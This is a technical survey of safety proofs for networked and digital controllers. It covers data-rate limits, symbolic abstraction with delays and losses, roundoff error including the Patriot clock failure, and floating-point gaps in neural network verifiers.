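A system with several state variables has a matrix in place of $a$. The eigenvalues of the matrix, $\lambda_i$, give the growth factors of its independent kinds of motion, and the condition becomes

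$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

With eigenvalues of 4, 1.5 and 0.5, the system needs more than 2 + 0.585 = 2.585 bits per step on average. The 0.5 eigenvalue adds nothing to the sum because its motion dies out by itself.

Sahai and Mitter credit Tatikonda with identifying this sum as the rate at which an unstable system produces information, and with showing that a noiseless link whose capacity exceeds that rate can stabilise the system. Nair and Evans extended the result to unbounded random disturbances. Kostina and colleagues trace the result for systems with one state variable and bounded disturbances to still earlier work.

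Stability is weaker than most safety requirements, which demand that the state never leave a particular region. *Robustness of critical bit rates for practical stabilization of networked control systems* (2016) gives a corresponding threshold for nonlinear systems on a noiseless link, namely the smallest bit rate at which some controller can keep every state from a given starting set inside a larger set. This rate depends on how quickly the number of control sequences needed to keep the states there grows with time. The theorem covers only certain regions, within which the system can be steered between states, so it doesn't provide a bit rate for an arbitrary safety formula.

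### Large disturbances and corrupted bits

If random disturbances have no upper limit, a code with fixed intervals eventually fails. A large enough disturbance pushes the state so far outside the range the code covers that the controller can't bring it back. Nair and Evans proved that this happens at any fixed bit rate.

Kostina and colleagues solve the problem with an adjustable range. For gains below 2, the sensor sends the sign of the deviation for several steps, then uses one bit to report whether the deviation is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and the range expands by a fixed factor at each step until it contains the state again. Normal operation then resumes. If large disturbances are rare enough, this method keeps an average of the deviation bounded, such as its mean square. It doesn't limit individual deviations, so it can't be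 used to prove a requirement such as $\Box\,(|x| \le 10)$.

When a channel flips bits at random, a wrong bit makes the controller look for the state in the wrong part of the interval, and the resulting error grows by a factor of $|a|$ per step until later messages correct it. Information theory's standard measure of such a channel is its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which messages can get through with an arbitrarily small chance of error if the receiver can wait long enough. Sahai and Mitter call this measure too optimistic because a controller can't wait.

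A channel with enough Shannon capacity can still lose packets too often for a controller to keep the average squared deviation bounded. Suppose each packet carries 100 bits and has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost. The Shannon capacity is 90 bits per step, far more than the 2 bits that $a = 4$ requires. But a run of $d$ losses has probability $0.1^d$ and multiplies the squared deviation by $16^d$. Since 0.1 × 16 is more than 1, the average squared deviation grows without limit. With a loss rate of 5 per cent, the product is 0.8 and a controller can keep the average bounded.

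The zero-error capacity, which allows no mistakes, is too pessimistic because it is zero if any bit may flip, in line with Almagor and Kupferman's result, even though a controller on such a channel can still keep average deviations small. Sahai and Mitter instead define *anytime capacity*, the rate at which a channel can carry bits if the chance that a bit is still misread has to fall exponentially with the time since it was sent. To keep the average squared deviation bounded when $a = 4$, that chance has to fall by more than a factor of 16 per step. They also show that on typical channels with random errors, no guarantee stronger than a bounded average is possible.

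*Part II of Sahai and Mitter's work* extends the analysis to several state variables. Each unstable eigenvalue imposes a separate requirement on the channel, because information about a fast-growing deviation has to become reliable sooner than information about a slow-growing one. A single capacity figure may therefore not be enough to determine whether the channel is adequate.

### Replacing the robot and its network by a finite model

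Engineers can use the data-rate theorem to check whether control is possible at all. To build a controller for a richer specification, such as visiting two places repeatedly while avoiding obstacles, they can use *symbolic abstraction*, which replaces a continuous system with a finite one. They divide the possible states into cells and list, for each cell and command, every cell the system might be in one sampling interval later. A synthesis algorithm then builds the controller from this finite model.

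A mathematical relation between the two systems allows the controller designed on the finite model to be used on the real, continuous system. Every command the algorithm may choose in the finite model must have a counterpart in the continuous system, and every outcome of that counterpart must match, to within a chosen accuracy, an outcome in the finite model. The controller therefore accounts for every outcome its commands can have in the continuous system, to within that accuracy.

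When a system communicates over a network, the model's state also includes messages in transit. *Symbolic Abstractions of Networked Control Systems* (Zamani, Mazo and colleagues, 2014) starts from an existing finite model of the machine without its network. It adds recent measurements and commands and their delays to the state, and lets each new delay take any value between a minimum and a maximum. This nondeterminism covers late messages, messages that arrive out of order, and old messages that the receiver discards because a newer one has already arrived.

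Borri, Pola and Di Benedetto (2014), in *Design of Symbolic Controllers for Networked Control Systems*, calculate the maximum delay from the parts of the control loop. They add up the waiting time for access to the network, the time to send the bits, any congestion and the computing time. Sending time is the length of the message, including overhead, divided by the link's lowest capacity. They then assume that at most $N$ messages go missing in a row, and treat each loss as a further delay:

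$$\Delta_{\max} = (1+N)\,\bar\Delta_{\max}$$

Here $\bar\Delta_{\max}$ is the maximum delay without losses.

Suppose that the robot's 8-bit reading, with 8 bits of overhead, takes 40 milliseconds to send at 400 bits per second, and that a 4-bit command takes 10. In each direction, access adds up to 10 milliseconds and congestion up to 15. Computing adds up to 10 more, so the maximum total delay is 110 milliseconds. The model counts delay in whole sampling intervals of 100 milliseconds, so this rounds up to two intervals. If two messages can be lost in a row, the maximum delay is 330 milliseconds, which rounds up to four intervals.

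In the model of Borri and colleagues, a command takes effect one delay after its measurement and stays in force until the next command replaces it, another delay later. Without losses, the robot may therefore be acting on a reading that is two delays (0.4 seconds) old, so at 2 metres per second its braking threshold has to be 1.8 metres instead of 1.2. With two successive losses, the age rises to 0.8 seconds and the threshold to 2.6 metres.

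Zamani and colleagues make delays easier to handle by making them all equal. A buffer holds each message until its age reaches the maximum delay. The controller then has a measurement of known age and a record of every command sent since, and can compute the current state from the two. The method requires synchronised clocks and a model of the machine that is accurate over the whole delay. Zamani and colleagues argue that small clock errors can be modelled as bounded sensor noise.

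In one case study, Zamani and colleagues model a simple robot on a 63-by-63-unit floor divided into 1-unit cells. The robot must visit two target areas repeatedly while avoiding nine obstacles. The finite model has 29,280 transitions without a network and 64 million with delays of two intervals in each direction. The software stored the 64 million transitions in about 15 kilobytes using binary decision diagrams, which share repeated structure, and found a controller in 4.7 seconds. The robot completed its task in simulation, including in a network simulator with random delays, but they did not test it on hardware.

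Longer delays quickly enlarge the model. If the maximum delay from controller to robot rises from two intervals to five, the number of transitions grows from 64 million to 260 billion. For the largest of three steered vehicles, with delays of four intervals in one direction and three in the other, constructing the model took about 40 hours.

### Does bandwidth need its own category?

Zamani and colleagues list five imperfections of a network: quantisation, lost messages, irregular sampling, varying delays, and rules about which nodes may transmit. They argue that bandwidth doesn't need to be listed separately because quantisation and delay together account for it. This is correct for a fixed message format on a link with a guaranteed minimum capacity. The number of bits determines the rounding step, the capacity determines the sending time, and nothing else about the link's speed affects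 the controller.

Bandwidth links rounding error to delay, but a model with separate entries for them lets an engineer set each independently. In the 100-bit-per-second example, the engineer could combine the 2-centimetre rounding error of an 8-bit reading with the 8-centimetre movement during a 4-bit message, and prove the robot safe with a margin of 10 centimetres. No message format on that link achieves both figures. Borri, Pola and Di Benedetto (2012), in *A Symbolic Approach to the Design of Nonlinear Networked Control Systems*, avoid this mistake by computing the minimum sending time from the number of quantised values, so a finer grid automatically increases the delay.

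Sending only the cell number may also not be enough, because in some finite models a single real state corresponds to several symbols. Zamani and colleagues construct a small example in which the controller should bring the system to a target and keep it there. If the sensor sends only one of two valid symbols, the system repeatedly leaves the target and returns. Either the sensor has to send all the valid symbols, which takes more bits, or the engineer has to build the finite model with a stricter relation that makes one symbol sufficient.

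A list of quantisation steps and delays does not reveal the minimum capacity the link needs. If synthesis fails for the plant with $a = 4$, the cause may be an unsuitable grid or a link that carries fewer than 2 bits per step, and refining the grid helps only in the first case. The 2012 method of Borri and colleagues can show that no controller exists at the desired accuracy, but it requires plants whose trajectories from nearby starting points converge. In the one-variable linear model, those are the plants with $|a| < 1$, for which the data-rate theorem requires no bits. Their 2014 method also covers unstable plants, but it cannot show that no controller exists.

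The claim by Zamani and colleagues therefore holds for checking one completed design, but an engineer who is still choosing the number of bits or buying the link needs to model bandwidth as a separate constraint.

### Limits on losses within a window

A limit on successive losses permits a link to lose every second message for ever. An *(m,k) constraint* is stricter and allows at most $m$ missing messages among any $k$ in a row. (Some authors instead use $m$ for the number that must arrive.)

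For the plant with $a = 4$ and 3-bit messages, each message that arrives halves the bound on the deviation, and each lost message multiplies it by 4. If the link loses every second message, a starting bound of 1 metre becomes 4, 2, 8, 4, 16 and then 8 metres, and it continues to double every two messages. The bound can therefore grow without limit even if the link never loses two messages in a row.

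With at most one loss in any four messages, the worst sequence is 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 metres. The bound never exceeds 4 metres and halves every four steps, which proves $\Box\,(|x| \le 4)$ for every pattern of losses that satisfies the constraint. More generally, in this model without disturbances, the uncertainty shrinks over each window if

$$R\left(1 - \frac{m}{k}\right) > \log_2 |a|$$

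This is the data-rate condition applied to the bits that are certain to arrive. In the example, 3 × ¾ = 2.25, which is just above the required 2. The sensor needs a way to detect which messages were lost, such as acknowledgements, because otherwise it and the controller would divide different intervals.

The length of the window doesn't affect the braking robot's safety. Each new reading replaces all earlier ones, so safety depends only on the longest gap, and an (m,k) constraint with $m$ smaller than $k$ allows a gap of $m$ messages however long the window is. A longer window only limits how often the robot brakes unnecessarily.

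### Timed automata for robot messages

The calculations so far assume a known maximum delay. Part of that delay comes from the robot's own software, where programs exchange messages through queues. Engineers can check this part of the delay with *timed automata*, finite-state machines with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can require a clock to be within certain limits and can reset it to zero. A model checker can examine every possible timing, even though time is continuous, by grouping clock values that allow the same behaviour.

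In such a model of the robot, one automaton publishes a distance reading every 100 milliseconds. Another represents the link and delivers each message after 10 to 50 milliseconds. A third represents the controller, which empties its queue every 250 milliseconds. Up to three readings can arrive before the controller next empties the queue, so the queue needs room for three to guarantee that none are lost.

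Luckcuck describes a published result of this kind, an overflow check on the Robot Operating System. The check rules out one cause of lost messages, but it doesn't show that readings are recent. If a controller works through a backlog of ten readings in order, at ten readings a second, it acts on a distance about a second old. At 2 metres per second, that distance is wrong by about 2 metres, even though no message was lost.

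ROS 2, the current generation of the software, lets engineers choose what happens to late and missing messages, and each choice needs a different model. "Best effort" delivery does not resend a lost message, while "reliable" delivery does, which turns the loss into a delay. Engineers can also set a queue to keep only the latest reading. Overflow is then harmless for the braking robot because the discarded readings are out of date, and the property to verify is that the reading in use is never more than, say, 0.2 seconds old. A timed automaton contains no distances or speeds, so a separate proof about braking has to assume this age limit.

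### When losses have no limit

A limit on successive losses is often hard to justify for a radio link. If each message independently has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, a robot that is sent ten a second will lose three or more in a row, breaking a limit of two, about 32 times an hour. Raising the limit to nine would reduce violations to about one in 35 years of continuous driving, but the formula of Borri and colleagues would then multiply the loss-free delay by ten instead of three. Real losses also tend to come in bursts, such as when the robot drives behind a metal shelf, which makes long gaps more common.

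| Model | Assumption about losses | Guarantee if losses have no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic model with losses as delay | At most $N$ in a row | None, because no maximum delay exists |
| (m,k) constraint | At most $m$ in any $k$ messages | None |
| Timed automaton with guaranteed delivery | Every message arrives within a set time | None that depends on delivery |
| Random losses | A known probability of loss | At best, a bounded average deviation |
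| Robot that brakes when readings are too old | None | No collision, but possibly no progress |

The last row places the limit on the robot instead of the network. Suppose the robot drives on only while its latest reading is at most 0.3 seconds old and exceeds 1.6 metres, and otherwise brakes. It travels at most 0.6 metres after that reading before it brakes, which leaves the 1 metre it needs to stop. The model can then allow any number of lost messages, including those a jammer blocks. The timer and the brakes have to work without the link, and each reading needs a trustworthy time stamp, since a long-delayed message would otherwise look new.

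This works because braking is safe without any information about the box. The plant with $a = 4$ has no action that is safe without information, and losing six messages in a row multiplies a deviation by 4,096.

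## What happens to a safety proof when the controller computes with finitely many bits?

A safety proof over the real numbers applies to a computer only if it allows for rounding error. If the proof permits an action that is only just safe, even a tiny error can make that action unsafe. Even with a perfect sensor and communication link, an engineer therefore needs a bound on the rounding error and a proof that tolerates any error up to that bound.

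### Fixed-point and floating-point numbers

A *fixed-point* number is stored as an integer, and its value is that integer times a fixed step. With $F$ binary digits after the point, the step is $2^{-F}$, so eight digits give steps of 1/256. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) assume that the hardware drops all further digits, which causes an error of up to one step. The digits before the point set the range, and a result outside that range overflows.

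A *floating-point* number stores a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, so its step grows with the size of the number. Banerjee, Lohar and Ghosh (2026), in *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations*, give the standard error model for one operation $\circ$ (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division):

$$x \circ_{\text{fl}} y = (x \circ y)(1+e) + d, \qquad |e| \le \varepsilon,\ |d| \le \delta$$

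The relative error limit ε is $2^{-11}$ for 16-bit numbers, $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-53}$ for 64-bit numbers. The term $d$ matters only for results very close to zero. The model excludes overflow, so a separate argument must show that none occurs.

The gap between adjacent 16-bit floating-point numbers grows to 0.25 just above 256. A 16-bit clock that adds 0.1 seconds at every tick therefore stops permanently at 256 seconds, because 256.1 rounds to 256.

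Roundoff accumulates when one calculation uses the result of another. Suppose the robot in the corridor moves at 2.1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and calculates its stopping distance, $v^2/4$, with eight binary digits after the point.

| Step | Exact value | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed $v$ | 2.1 | 2.0977 |
| Square $v^2$ | 4.41 | 4.3984 |
| Stopping distance $v^2/4$ | 1.1025 | 1.0977 |

The result is almost 5 millimetres too short, which is a small error but an unsafe one. About half of it comes from storing the speed, because squaring multiplies the speed's error by about 4.2 before the division by 4. Once an analysis has bounded the error for every speed the robot can reach, the engineer can add a few millimetres to the braking threshold, as for sensor noise.

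Daisy, a tool that Teuber and colleagues use, computes such bounds with interval or affine arithmetic. Affine arithmetic represents each error by a symbol, much as RLola does for sensor errors.

### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to an error in calculating time.

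After the radar detected a missile, the software predicted where it would appear next from its speed and the time of the last detection. The radar then processed signals only from the *range gate*, an area around that point. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software converted this count to seconds in 24-bit registers.

One tenth has no finite binary form. It begins 0.000110011 and repeats for ever. GAO's figures match a register that keeps 23 binary digits after the point and drops the rest. In steps of $2^{-23}$, one tenth is 838,860.8 steps, and the register holds 838,860. The error per tick is therefore

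$$\frac{0.8}{2^{23}} \approx 9.537 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{seconds}$$

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the error had grown to

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 9.537 \times 10^{-8} \approx 0.3433\ \text{seconds}$$

GAO lists the resulting shift of the range gate:

| Hours of operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
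| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target lay outside the range gate. The 687-metre shift implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Both distances are more than four times the shift at 20 hours.

The prediction depends on the time between two detections, though, so the same conversion error in both times would almost have cancelled. For detections one second apart, the remaining error would have been about a millionth of a second, or 2 millimetres of missile travel. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains why it didn't cancel. The program needed a more accurate conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had inserted it in only some of them. This partial fix made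 the result worse, because the software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the difference contained the error of the whole 100 hours.

The designers had expected the Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place. Restarting it took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Israeli data had shown that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. Four days before the attack, the Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Skeel also reports serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds, so even an accurate clock might not have saved the barracks.

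### When rounding makes a stable loop unstable

The Patriot's error grew because the clock kept counting. A controller can also amplify a rounding error through its own feedback. Take a plant in which a deviation from the target grows by a factor of 2.2 per step, and a controller that subtracts 1.24 times the deviation:

$$x(k+1) = 2.2\,x(k) - 1.24\,x(k) = 0.96\,x(k)$$

In exact arithmetic, each step multiplies the deviation by 2.2 − 1.24 = 0.96, so every deviation shrinks by 4 per cent per step and the loop is stable. A controller that keeps only three binary digits after the point truncates 1.24 to 1.125. The factor becomes 2.2 − 1.125 = 1.075, and every deviation grows. After 50 steps, a deviation of 1 metre has grown to 37 metres, whereas in exact arithmetic it would have shrunk to 13 centimetres.

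Rounding the results of calculations has a different effect from rounding the coefficient. If the gain is 1.25, which three digits represent exactly, the factor is 0.95, so the loop shrinks old errors at every step. Dropping up to 0.125 from each product adds a new error each time, and the total is eventually at most 0.125/(1 − 0.95) = 2.5 metres. The loop is stable, but this bound is too large to prove that the deviation stays within 1 metre.

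Abate, Bessa and colleagues (2016), in *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants*, present a cruise control system as a realistic case of the first effect. The plant is $0.0264/(z-0.9998)$, where $z$ stands for a shift of one time step, here 0.2 seconds. This means that the next speed is 0.9998 times the current speed plus 0.0264 times the command. The controller computes each command $u$ from its own two previous commands and the latest three speed errors $e$:

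$$u(k) = 1.844\,u(k-1) - 0.8496\,u(k-2) + 2.72\,e(k) - 4.153\,e(k-1) + 1.896\,e(k-2)$$

Abate and colleagues report that the loop becomes unstable when this controller stores its coefficients with 4 integer and 16 fractional bits, so that 2.72, for example, becomes 2.719986. Earlier researchers had claimed that the controller stabilises the car.

The printed coefficients do not support that explanation. A linear loop is stable if every root of its characteristic polynomial has an absolute value below 1. For this plant and controller, the polynomial is

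$$z^3 - 2.7720\,z^2 + 2.5836\,z - 0.7994$$

with roots of about 0.742 and 1.015 ± 0.217i. The last two have an absolute value of about 1.04, so deviations already grow over the real numbers. Storing the coefficients in 16 fractional bits moves the roots by less than 0.001. Either the coefficients contain a misprint or the original controller was never stable, and in neither case do these numbers show that rounding caused the instability.

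Banerjee and colleagues report a failure in a simulation of a different cruise controller. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, its control cost, a score that combines deviation and control effort, was 341,106. With 16-bit numbers, the cost was "not a number", the marker that floating-point hardware returns for an undefined result. They attribute the failure to accumulated roundoff. Overflow is another possible cause if the simulation also computed the cost in 16 bits, since the largest 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504.

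### Modelling the machine exactly and the plant by intervals

Abate and colleagues search for controllers whose coefficients already fit the machine's number format, so the machine can store the verified controller without rounding it.

The physical plant still follows real-number equations, and engineers know its coefficients only approximately. The tool, DSSynth, represents each coefficient by an interval with *outward rounding*, which rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. With 16 fractional bits, 0.0264 becomes the interval from 1,730 to 1,731 steps of 2⁻¹⁶, which contains the exact value. Every later calculation also rounds outwards. If the plant's coefficients lie in the original intervals and the loop is stable for all values in the final intervals, the loop is stable for the real plant.

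DSSynth works in a loop:

1. It proposes a controller that stabilises every plant on a short list.
2. It searches the permitted plants for one that the controller fails to stabilise. If it finds one, it adds that plant to the list and returns to step 1.
3. If it finds none, it repeats the check with intervals, because the search in step 2 uses rounded arithmetic and could have missed a failure.
4. If the interval check fails, DSSynth represents the plant with more bits, clears the list and starts again.

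For the cruise control example, the search began with 16 integer and 24 fractional bits for the plant. The interval check rejected the first serious candidate, so the search moved to 20 and 28 bits and found a controller that passed. With this controller, the loop's roots all have an absolute value of about 0.45 or less, so that result is correct.

DSSynth found stable controllers for 20 of 23 benchmark problems, including a satellite, a helicopter and an inverted pendulum. The faster of two versions of the tool took less than a minute on half of the 23 problems. One satellite controller needed only 3 integer and 5 fractional bits.

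A stable system can still leave the safe region on its way to the target. In *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues (2017) therefore check the possible states step by step up to a *completeness threshold*. If no violation has occurred by that step, none can occur later. A faster version computes a set that contains all future states at once. The median time for their benchmarks was 7.9 seconds.

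In *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues extend this work from fixed-point to floating-point controllers. Their model checker translates each instruction of the controller's C program into a formula over individual bits that reproduces the machine's rounding exactly. The method requires a linear plant and a controller with access to every state variable, and the safety requirement applies only at the sampling instants.

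### Adding roundoff to a program proof

Engineers often want to prove something about an existing controller's code without redesigning the controller. Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025), in *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, start from an invariant set, a region that the state never leaves once inside. They first prove the invariant for real arithmetic and then account for floating-point errors in the proof about the code.

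A one-variable example shows what the second stage requires. Suppose the program computes $x := 0.95x + w$, where the disturbance $w$ is at most 0.1 in either direction. Over the real numbers, the condition $|x| \le 2$ is an invariant, because 0.95 × 2 + 0.1 = 2. But it leaves no margin, and any upward rounding error can break it. The wider condition $|x| \le 3$ leads to at most 2.95 after one step, which leaves 0.05 for roundoff. A proof can state this as a *Hoare triple*, a condition before the code, the code itself and a condition after it:

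$$\{|x| \le 3\}\quad x := 0.95x + w\quad \{|x| \le 3 - \rho\}$$

If this triple holds over the real numbers and the computed result differs from the exact one by at most ρ, then $|x| \le 3$ is an invariant of the floating-point program.

In practice the sets are ellipsoids in many dimensions, and the proof also has to cover uncertainty about the plant. Suppose a signal θ equals another signal φ multiplied by an unknown factor of size at most α. Khalife and colleagues replace the unknown factor with the condition $\theta^2 \le \alpha^2\varphi^2$, which a program verifier can handle. More complicated uncertainties, including delays, have similar conditions. Each condition allows every behavior of the real uncertainty and possibly others, so the proof is sound but may fail for a safe controller.

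To prove properties of the vehicle as well as its controller, they write the plant's equations as *ghost code*, annotations in comments that the verifier reads and the compiler ignores. The executable controller stays unchanged, which suits certification rules for airborne software. They verified closed-loop properties of a hovercraft with four thrusters and a rotating system with two masses. For field-tested controllers of a drone and an underwater vehicle, they proved only properties of the controllers' state and outputs.

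### A game between a controller and its errors

Teuber and colleagues ask whether a control rule already proved safe over the real numbers leaves any room for error. They call such a rule a *control envelope* because it permits a range of actions in each state.

Their example is a simpler robot than the one in the corridor. It is at distance $p$ from a wall, chooses its speed $v$ directly and keeps that speed for a control cycle of length $T$. If it can only move forwards, the envelope is

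$$v \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p - Tv \ge 0$$

Over the real numbers this is safe, since the robot never covers more than the remaining distance. But at $p = 0$ the only permitted speed is 0, and any forward error causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because the robot can drift forwards in every cycle and cannot move back. If the envelope also permits negative speeds, the robot can compensate for an error by reversing.

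Teuber and colleagues express this as a game in differential game logic, an extension of differential dynamic logic with two players. A player called Demon chooses the control actions and tries to keep the system safe. A player called Angel chooses the errors and every open choice in the environment. The envelope is robust if Demon has a winning strategy, which means that the following formula is true:

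$$\mathit{pre} \rightarrow \big[(\mathit{sense};\ \mathit{ctl}^{\,d};\ \mathit{perturb};\ \mathit{env})^*\big]\ \mathit{post}$$

The condition *pre* describes the starting states and *post* the safe states. In each pass, Angel first distorts the sensor reading within a bound. Demon then chooses an action from the envelope *ctl*, as the superscript $d$ indicates. Angel changes that action within another bound. This change can represent roundoff, an inaccurate motor or both. Finally, the physical system moves.

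A robust envelope has a suitable action in every state, but a particular controller may still choose a bad one. The main theorem reduces safety of the controller to a condition on a single pass:

$$\forall x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3:\ \ I(x_0)\wedge S(x_0,x_1)\wedge N(x_1,x_2)\wedge P(x_2,x_3)\ \rightarrow\ C(x_0,x_3)$$

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $I(x_0)$ | The true state satisfies the loop invariant from the original safety proof |
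| $S(x_0,x_1)$ | The sensor error is within its bound |
| $N(x_1,x_2)$ | The controller computes this action, over the reals, from the reported state |
| $P(x_2,x_3)$ | The combined roundoff and actuator error is within its bound |
| $C(x_0,x_3)$ | The envelope permits the distorted action in the true state |

If this condition holds, the controller is safe for any number of passes. The original proof covers every action the envelope permits and shows that the invariant still holds after the physical motion, so the same argument applies to the next pass. The condition is decidable because it contains no differential equations. Replacing the controller with "there is an action in the envelope" gives a similar test for whether the envelope is robust. A robust envelope can fail that test if the invariant includes states that the system never reaches.

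The robot's controller shows how the margin works. It uses the formula

$$v = M - \frac{100}{p+10}$$

With $M = 10$ the controller is safe over the real numbers, but at the wall it commands a speed of exactly 0, which leaves no room for error. Teuber and colleagues lower $M$ to 9.5 and prove the controller safe when $T = 1$ and both the sensor error and the output error can reach 0.25. Suppose the robot is touching the wall and the sensor reports a distance of 0.25. The controller commands a speed of −0.256, and the worst output error raises it to −0.006, so the robot still moves away from the wall, but with almost no margin left.

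The engineer can then use the bound on the output error to work out how many bits the controller needs. A 32-bit fixed-point version has a roundoff error of at most 0.00000537, far below the allowance of 0.25. Daisy assigned different widths to different variables and produced a version that needs at most 17 bits and takes 30 clock cycles instead of 68. Roundoff and motor error share the allowance, so an engineer with an inaccurate motor has to divide it between them.

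### Bit widths for cars and aircraft

The larger case studies use neural networks as controllers. In the first, a network with 256 nodes and more than 12,000 parameters sets the acceleration of a car following another. The original envelope was not robust because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised it, proved the new version safe, and verified the network for acceleration errors of up to 1.0.

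The second car controller chooses among braking, coasting and accelerating. Near the boundary between two choices, a tiny roundoff error can change the choice. The proof therefore has to show that wherever an error of up to 0.01 can do this, the new choice is also safe.

The system in the aircraft study advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its full set of networks is unsafe even with exact real arithmetic, so Teuber and colleagues verified only the two that an earlier proof had shown to be safe. These networks are used when the current advice is "do not climb" or "do not descend".

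| Network | Bits with one width throughout | Total bits saved by mixed widths | Verification without errors | Verification with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, continuous acceleration | 32 | 3.66% | 2.0 min | 9.3 min |
| Car, three choices | 32 | 2.14% | 59 s | 1 min |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 42 | 6.18% | 18.9 min | 27.5 min |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 42 | 5.2% | 15.8 min | 19.1 min |

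The mixed-width version of the first car network uses 31 and 32 bits, and that of the second uses 29 to 32. These widths are large for errors as big as 1.0, since the small robot controller needed only 17 bits for an error of 0.25. The tool has to bound the worst error across thousands of operations, and its bound may be much larger than any actual error. Mixed widths saved little storage and almost no running time in these networks, so the main benefit is the proved error bound.

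### What an infinite-time guarantee assumes

Teuber and colleagues' guarantee has no time limit, provided the error bounds hold in every control cycle. The Patriot's clock error kept growing, so it would eventually have exceeded any fixed bound. The car controllers avoid this growth because they compute each acceleration from the current distance and relative speed, so one cycle's roundoff affects the next only through the car's motion. If a controller kept a running total, the model would also have to include that stored value.

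The physical model must also be correct, including its limit on the time between decisions, and the system must start in a state the proof covers. The roundoff bound applies only to inputs within the analysed range, which is 0 to 100 for the robot. In the car and aircraft studies, the game includes errors only in the controller's output, so those guarantees assume exact sensors, although the method can also represent sensor errors.

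The proof also assumes that Daisy's bound is correct, that the hardware compiler preserves the arithmetic Daisy analysed, and that the neural network verifier did not miss a violation, for instance through rounding in its own calculations.

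## Do neural network verifiers account for the arithmetic of the deployed network?

Most neural network verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) names seven verifiers, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. The difference seems rarely to matter for ordinary images and ordinarily trained networks, but someone can build a network that passes verification and then gives different answers on a real computer.

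### Local robustness and bound propagation

A classifier is *locally robust* at an input if no other input within a small distance changes its answer. For a network $N$, an input $x$ and a radius $r$, this means

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\|\le r\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(N(x'))=\mathrm{class}(N(x))$$

Suppose the robot's camera network computes one score for "obstacle" and one for "clear", and outputs the label with the higher score. If the network is locally robust at an image of a box that it labels "obstacle", no change of up to $r$ in the pixels can switch the label to "clear". The label may still be wrong, because a network can misclassify an image and all nearby images in the same way. Robustness therefore doesn't replace measured error rates for perception.

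*Bound propagation* certifies local robustness by computing a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its score for "obstacle" is $h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ and its score for "clear" is $h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$. The margin is $m=h_1-h_2$, and the network outputs "obstacle" whenever $m$ is positive.

| Quantity | Value at the image | Range for $r=0.1$ | Range for $r=0.2$ |
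|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $m$ | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

For changes of up to 0.1 in each input, the margin stays positive, so the network is robust. For changes of up to 0.2, the method is inconclusive, although the network is still robust because $m=2x_2$ throughout the region and never falls below 0.2. Plain intervals can't show this because they treat the $x_1$ in $h_1$ and the $x_1$ in $h_2$ as unrelated, which is the dependency problem that also affects monitors. Verifiers such as CROWN and DeepPoly keep linear expressions in the inputs, which lets such terms cancel.

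These methods are *incomplete*, meaning they sometimes fail to prove a true property. A *complete* verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. MIPVerify, for example, solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest margin in the region. Complete verifiers are slower, and because they are exact, they have no slack to absorb rounding errors.

### One sum, two answers

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers lie 8 apart. Adding 1 to $10^8$ therefore gives $10^8$ again, and the order of operations decides the result:

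$$(10^8+1)-10^8=0 \qquad\qquad (10^8-10^8)+1=1$$

Each neuron in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the software library and the processor determine the order of addition. ONNX, a common file format for networks, doesn't specify that order, so two computers can run the same file and get different outputs because their rounding errors differ.

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the output of the ideal network, which computes with real numbers. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. Outward rounding can make a verifier theoretically sound without making it practically sound.

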